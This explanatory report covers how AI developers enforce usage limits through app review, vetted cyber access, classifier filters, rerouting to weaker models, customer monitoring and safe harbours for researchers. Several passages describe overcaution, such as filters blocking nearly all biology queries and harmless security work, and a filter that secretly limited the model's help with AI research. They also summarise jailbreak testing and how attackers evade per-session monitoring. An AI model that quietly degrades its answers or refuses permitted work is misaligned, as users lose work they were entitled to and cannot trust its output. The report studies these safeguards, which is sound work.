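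Regulation based on intended use works well for narrow AI tools. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specified which camera to use. Researchers had tested the system for that purpose, so a clinic knew what the evidence covered. The clinic could still use it off-label, as doctors can with most devices.

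A general chatbot can do much of what a medical device does without its developer claiming a medical use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Decision Support*, gave medical scenarios to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Both readily produced the kind of advice that could make software a medical device, even though the prompts explained the FDA's criteria. Neither model had FDA authorisation for such use.

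Under US medical device regulation, a stated intended use can help the developer without restraining anyone. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it let users connect their medical records but stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a company's knowledge that customers use its product in other ways does not by itself establish a new intended use. A developer may therefore know that many people ask its chatbot for a diagnosis and still avoid device regulation, as long as its marketing and the product's design are consistent with the disclaimer.

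## Which technical and commercial controls enforce a stated limit?

A developer can enforce a limit without legal force by turning away customers or blocking requests that would violate it. Other companies an integrator depends on, such as its payment processor or insurer, can also impose limits. These controls differ mainly in whether they are based on the integrator's plans or only on the text that passes through the model.

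### OpenAI's review of each application

When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, it had to approve each app before the app could go live. According to OpenAI (2020), reviewers asked whether the company supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the app was, who its end users would be, and how the integrator planned to handle misuse. Apps that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject were the most worrying. An integrator could reduce the risk by filtering the output, limiting its length or having a person check it.

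Packt's *Going live*, a guide for integrators, explains that OpenAI treated an app as live once it had more than five users, even if they all worked for the same company. An integrator that launched without approval could lose its API key without warning and might lose its account permanently.

OpenAI relaxed its app review process in stages. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for new customers but still reviewed apps before launch. On 25 October 2022, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, it let integrators launch without waiting for approval if they followed its policies. At that stage, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes on its registration form. Two weeks later it dropped registration too, expecting monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing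 up-front friction", as quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

Monitoring certainly made launching easier. It may also have caught more misuse, because it continues after launch, while a reviewer sees only one short demonstration. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published violation rates from before and after the change. The two methods also catch different problems. A reviewer who asked about end users would have learned immediately that the algebra tutor was for teenagers, whereas a monitoring system has to infer this from the pupils' questions.

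### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

A few capabilities again require approval before use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic later extended the scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

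Security teams can now apply through a standing scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
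| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration number, and those applying for Red Team Access also send evidence such as staff certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

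Anthropic also ties approval to a particular use. A security firm with Defense Access, for example, may use Claude to check its own servers. It needs another approval to sell a service in which its staff use Claude and send customers a finished report, and a further one to sell a product that uses Claude behind the scenes. It can't yet get approval for a chatbot that customers prompt themselves. If it sells any of these without permission, Anthropic may remove it from the programme. This process is similar to OpenAI's 2020 review but applies only to security.

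Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions. If a company adds too many users, for example, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. For other conditions, Anthropic relies largely on what the company tells it. An in-house testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic isn't present during the test.

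OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must pass an identity check and, since September 2026, log in with a physical security device. Members who don't do so return to the ordinary level of access. Under OpenAI's contract, if someone misuses a customer's special access and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. This gives companies a good financial reason to monitor how their staff use the access.

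There seem to be no public figures on how many applicants either company rejects, or how often approved users break the rules.

### Signing up as a toy maker

Most integrators face only light checks. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG, the consumer group that tested the talking bear Kumma, tried to sign up with five AI developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

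NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models. At least five were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google told PIRG that integrators may not use its models in products for minors. Some sellers may be lying about the model, so the adverts don't prove that Google failed to detect five customers breaking this rule.

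The test shows that four of the five developers had no meaningful check before granting access. It is weaker evidence about enforcement after that point. OpenAI replied that it runs classifiers to protect minors and acts against integrators that break its rules, but no child ever used the mock bear, so those classifiers would have had little to detect.

An AI developer could easily add a question about minors to its sign-up form. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. The developer could then test those products itself, as PIRG did. The question has little value if nobody looks at the answers, and some integrators would answer falsely.

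### Refusals and rerouted requests

Once an integrator has access, the model itself may refuse a request. Developers base these refusals partly on their own policies. Klyman notes that OpenAI filtered GPT-4's training data to remove some content that violated its usage policies, then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. The harms that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid match the uses its licence prohibits.

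Training doesn't cover every rule equally well. OpenAI had banned academic dishonesty, but the GPT Store tests showed that it hadn't reliably trained the model to refuse requests for help with it.

Developers can add a second layer of control outside the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but adds classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

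In tests where nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside partner sent harmful single requests, some of them using 30 publicly known evasion techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on almost any request, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. No comparable test results exist for vetting or written rules. But Anthropic chose to publish these results, and they show that the filter blocks forbidden requests, not how many attacks it has prevented.

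Anthropic also built a filter to enforce its existing contractual ban on using Claude to develop competing models. In Fable 5's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it would limit the model's help with building advanced language models and that users would not see when this happened. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. Requests it flags now go to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests do.

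When a safeguard is visible, integrators know they have reached a limit and can look up the rule. With the hidden version, a company would probably have concluded that Claude was bad at the task. That might have stopped the work, but nobody would have learned about the restriction.

### What a filter can't see

Filters work best when the text itself shows the prohibited use, as with a request for malware. But limitation statements usually concern the setting, such as who relies on the answer and whether anyone has tested the model there.

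Suppose two hospitals use the same model to turn recorded consultations into medical notes. The first spent three months comparing the notes with recordings and requires doctors to correct each one. The second started using the tool without testing it, and its doctors approve notes without reading them. The second hospital is ignoring the advice on nearly every model card, but both hospitals send the model a transcript and ask for a summary, so no classifier could tell their requests apart. A filter that blocked all medical notes would stop the second hospital, but it would also stop the first.

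Integrators rarely mention in their instructions to the model whether anyone has run a pilot. The developer also cannot see whether a person reviews the model's answer, because any review happens after the answer has left the developer's servers. The licence scanners that McDuff and colleagues discuss cannot detect the deployment setting either.

Someone has to question the integrator or visit in person to check the setting where a model is used. OpenAI's reviewers used to ask such questions, and Anthropic still does for cybersecurity. For an ordinary medical or educational product, the model developer usually relies on the integrator's promise to follow the policy.

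### Hosts, app stores and payment companies

Companies other than the developer, such as model hosts, can add their own checks. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. They describe models as unusually hard to moderate because a model can both contain objectionable material and serve as a general tool. A host can inspect a photograph before deciding whether to remove it, but it can't list everything a model might produce. Klyman cites their work as evidence that hosts have struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models.

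Hosts act in conspicuous cases. In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Hugging Face also lets developers put a model behind a form that requires people to give their details and accept the licence before downloading it. The form shows people the restrictions, which a label on a model card may not. But the check happens only once, and the host doesn't see how people use the model after downloading it.

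A cloud host that runs the model sees more of how it is used, and developers have begun to require the host's customers to share data with them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 applied to traffic through other companies' platforms as well as its own. On one of Google's cloud services, customers in the Cyber Verification Program must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. These requirements partly address Klyman's doubt that hosts will enforce developers' rules, because developers can now look for some violations themselves.

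Reviewers at Apple's and Google's app stores know an app's age rating and can try it out, so they may learn more about the algebra tutor than the model's developer does. If they object, the company loses its listing. But they apply their own rules and have no particular reason to read the model's card. They also miss problems that reporters find. In 2024, Apple removed several apps that promised to create nude images of people, after 404 Media sent it links to them.

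Payment companies have more power than any of these controls over a business that depends on card sales. Civitai banned model variants depicting real people in May 2025 because of pressure from payment companies, though its card processor stopped serving the site that month anyway. Stable Diffusion's licence had prohibited some of the same uses for years with much less effect, because Civitai's income had never depended on complying with it. But a payment company acts on its own view of legal and reputational risk. It might ignore a dangerous medical chatbot and drop a lawful art site without reading a statement of intended use for either.

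### Insurers and buyers

Insurers can make it expensive to ignore a stated limit. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. An integrator whose policy has the exclusion must bear those losses or buy separate cover. This gives it a reason to be careful with generative AI in general, but isn't tied to any particular stated limit. A more specific policy could pay for wrong exam marks only if a teacher had reviewed them, which would make the developer's rule a condition of cover. The insurer would probably check only after a claim, when it would save money by finding that nobody had reviewed the marks.

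A buyer can enforce a limit more directly by writing it into the purchase contract. If the school that wants AI-marked exams finds a warning about geometry on the model's card, it could require the tutoring company to send every geometry answer to a teacher, report its error rate each term, and accept a lower fee if the rate exceeds 2%. Unlike the warning, these terms would legally bind the company, and the school is well placed to notice a breach because its own teachers would be receiving the answers.

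Model clauses for public bodies in the EU, updated in 2025, have the parties state an AI system's intended purpose in the contract. Nobody seems to have measured whether such clauses change what suppliers do. They also depend on the buyer having the skill to write them and the bargaining power to insist on them. A powerful buyer may instead push for fewer limits, as the US Department of Defense did when it demanded "all lawful uses".

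### Blocked work

Strict filters stop a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The effect therefore varied widely between customers, even though the average was under 5% of sessions. The algebra tutor would hardly have noticed the filters, while a biology tutor would have got answers from Opus 4.8 in nearly every lesson.

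In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. If the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic now let Fable 5 answer about 85 of every 100 biology questions that the first filter had diverted two months earlier. Most of these were probably everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug design still goes to a weaker model unless the researcher gains vetted access.

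According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters on the next version. Part of that drop came from a change in the rules, which now let the model look for software flaws but not write code that exploits them, so the 60% figure overstates how much better the filters became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The filters will still block some harmless requests as a precaution, according to Anthropic's system card.

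Rerouting also complicates the testing that developers recommend. A hospital that had tested Fable 5 could have received many of its answers from Opus 4.8, which it might not have tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Some also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have stored them. Integrators therefore had less independent evidence of the model's weaknesses.

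### Watching the customers

A developer can't enforce much without reading what customers send. Klyman warns that such monitoring could lead to privacy breaches if the developer protects the data poorly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough, because a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic kept Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for this reason.

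Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that confidentiality rules made this hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed a system in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated software searches them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber weapons or the use of stolen passwords, and sends warnings to the customer. Anthropic's staff don't need to see the records.

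This arrangement makes sense if the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee. It is much weaker if the customer's management has approved the forbidden use, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. The system also wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no stored data in the meantime. By Anthropic's own argument, it would have had trouble detecting misuse spread across those customers' sessions.

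### A safe harbour for researchers

Safety researchers test models by asking for things that usage policies forbid, so enforcement can stop them too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked at seven major developers with such policies. Klyman reports that none of the seven fully exempted researchers. A researcher who got a model to produce something dangerous in order to report the weakness could lose the account needed to finish the study.

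Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the same work. To stop criminals from claiming to be researchers, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vet people in advance, or offer an independent appeal after a suspension.

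Some developers already give outside researchers some access. Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave one outside researcher the same access as an employee, and that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of their leading models. Independent researchers can also apply for the lowest level of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. But Anthropic can refuse or withdraw access as it sees fit, which is a weak guarantee for someone who plans to publish embarrassing results. Published weights help people study the model, but not the filters and account checks that a company runs around it.

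Under a safe harbour, filters would still block some of researchers' requests. The safe harbour would mainly protect people who test whether developers enforce their own rules. For example, someone who builds a mock toy to see if a developer notices may be breaking the rule they are testing.
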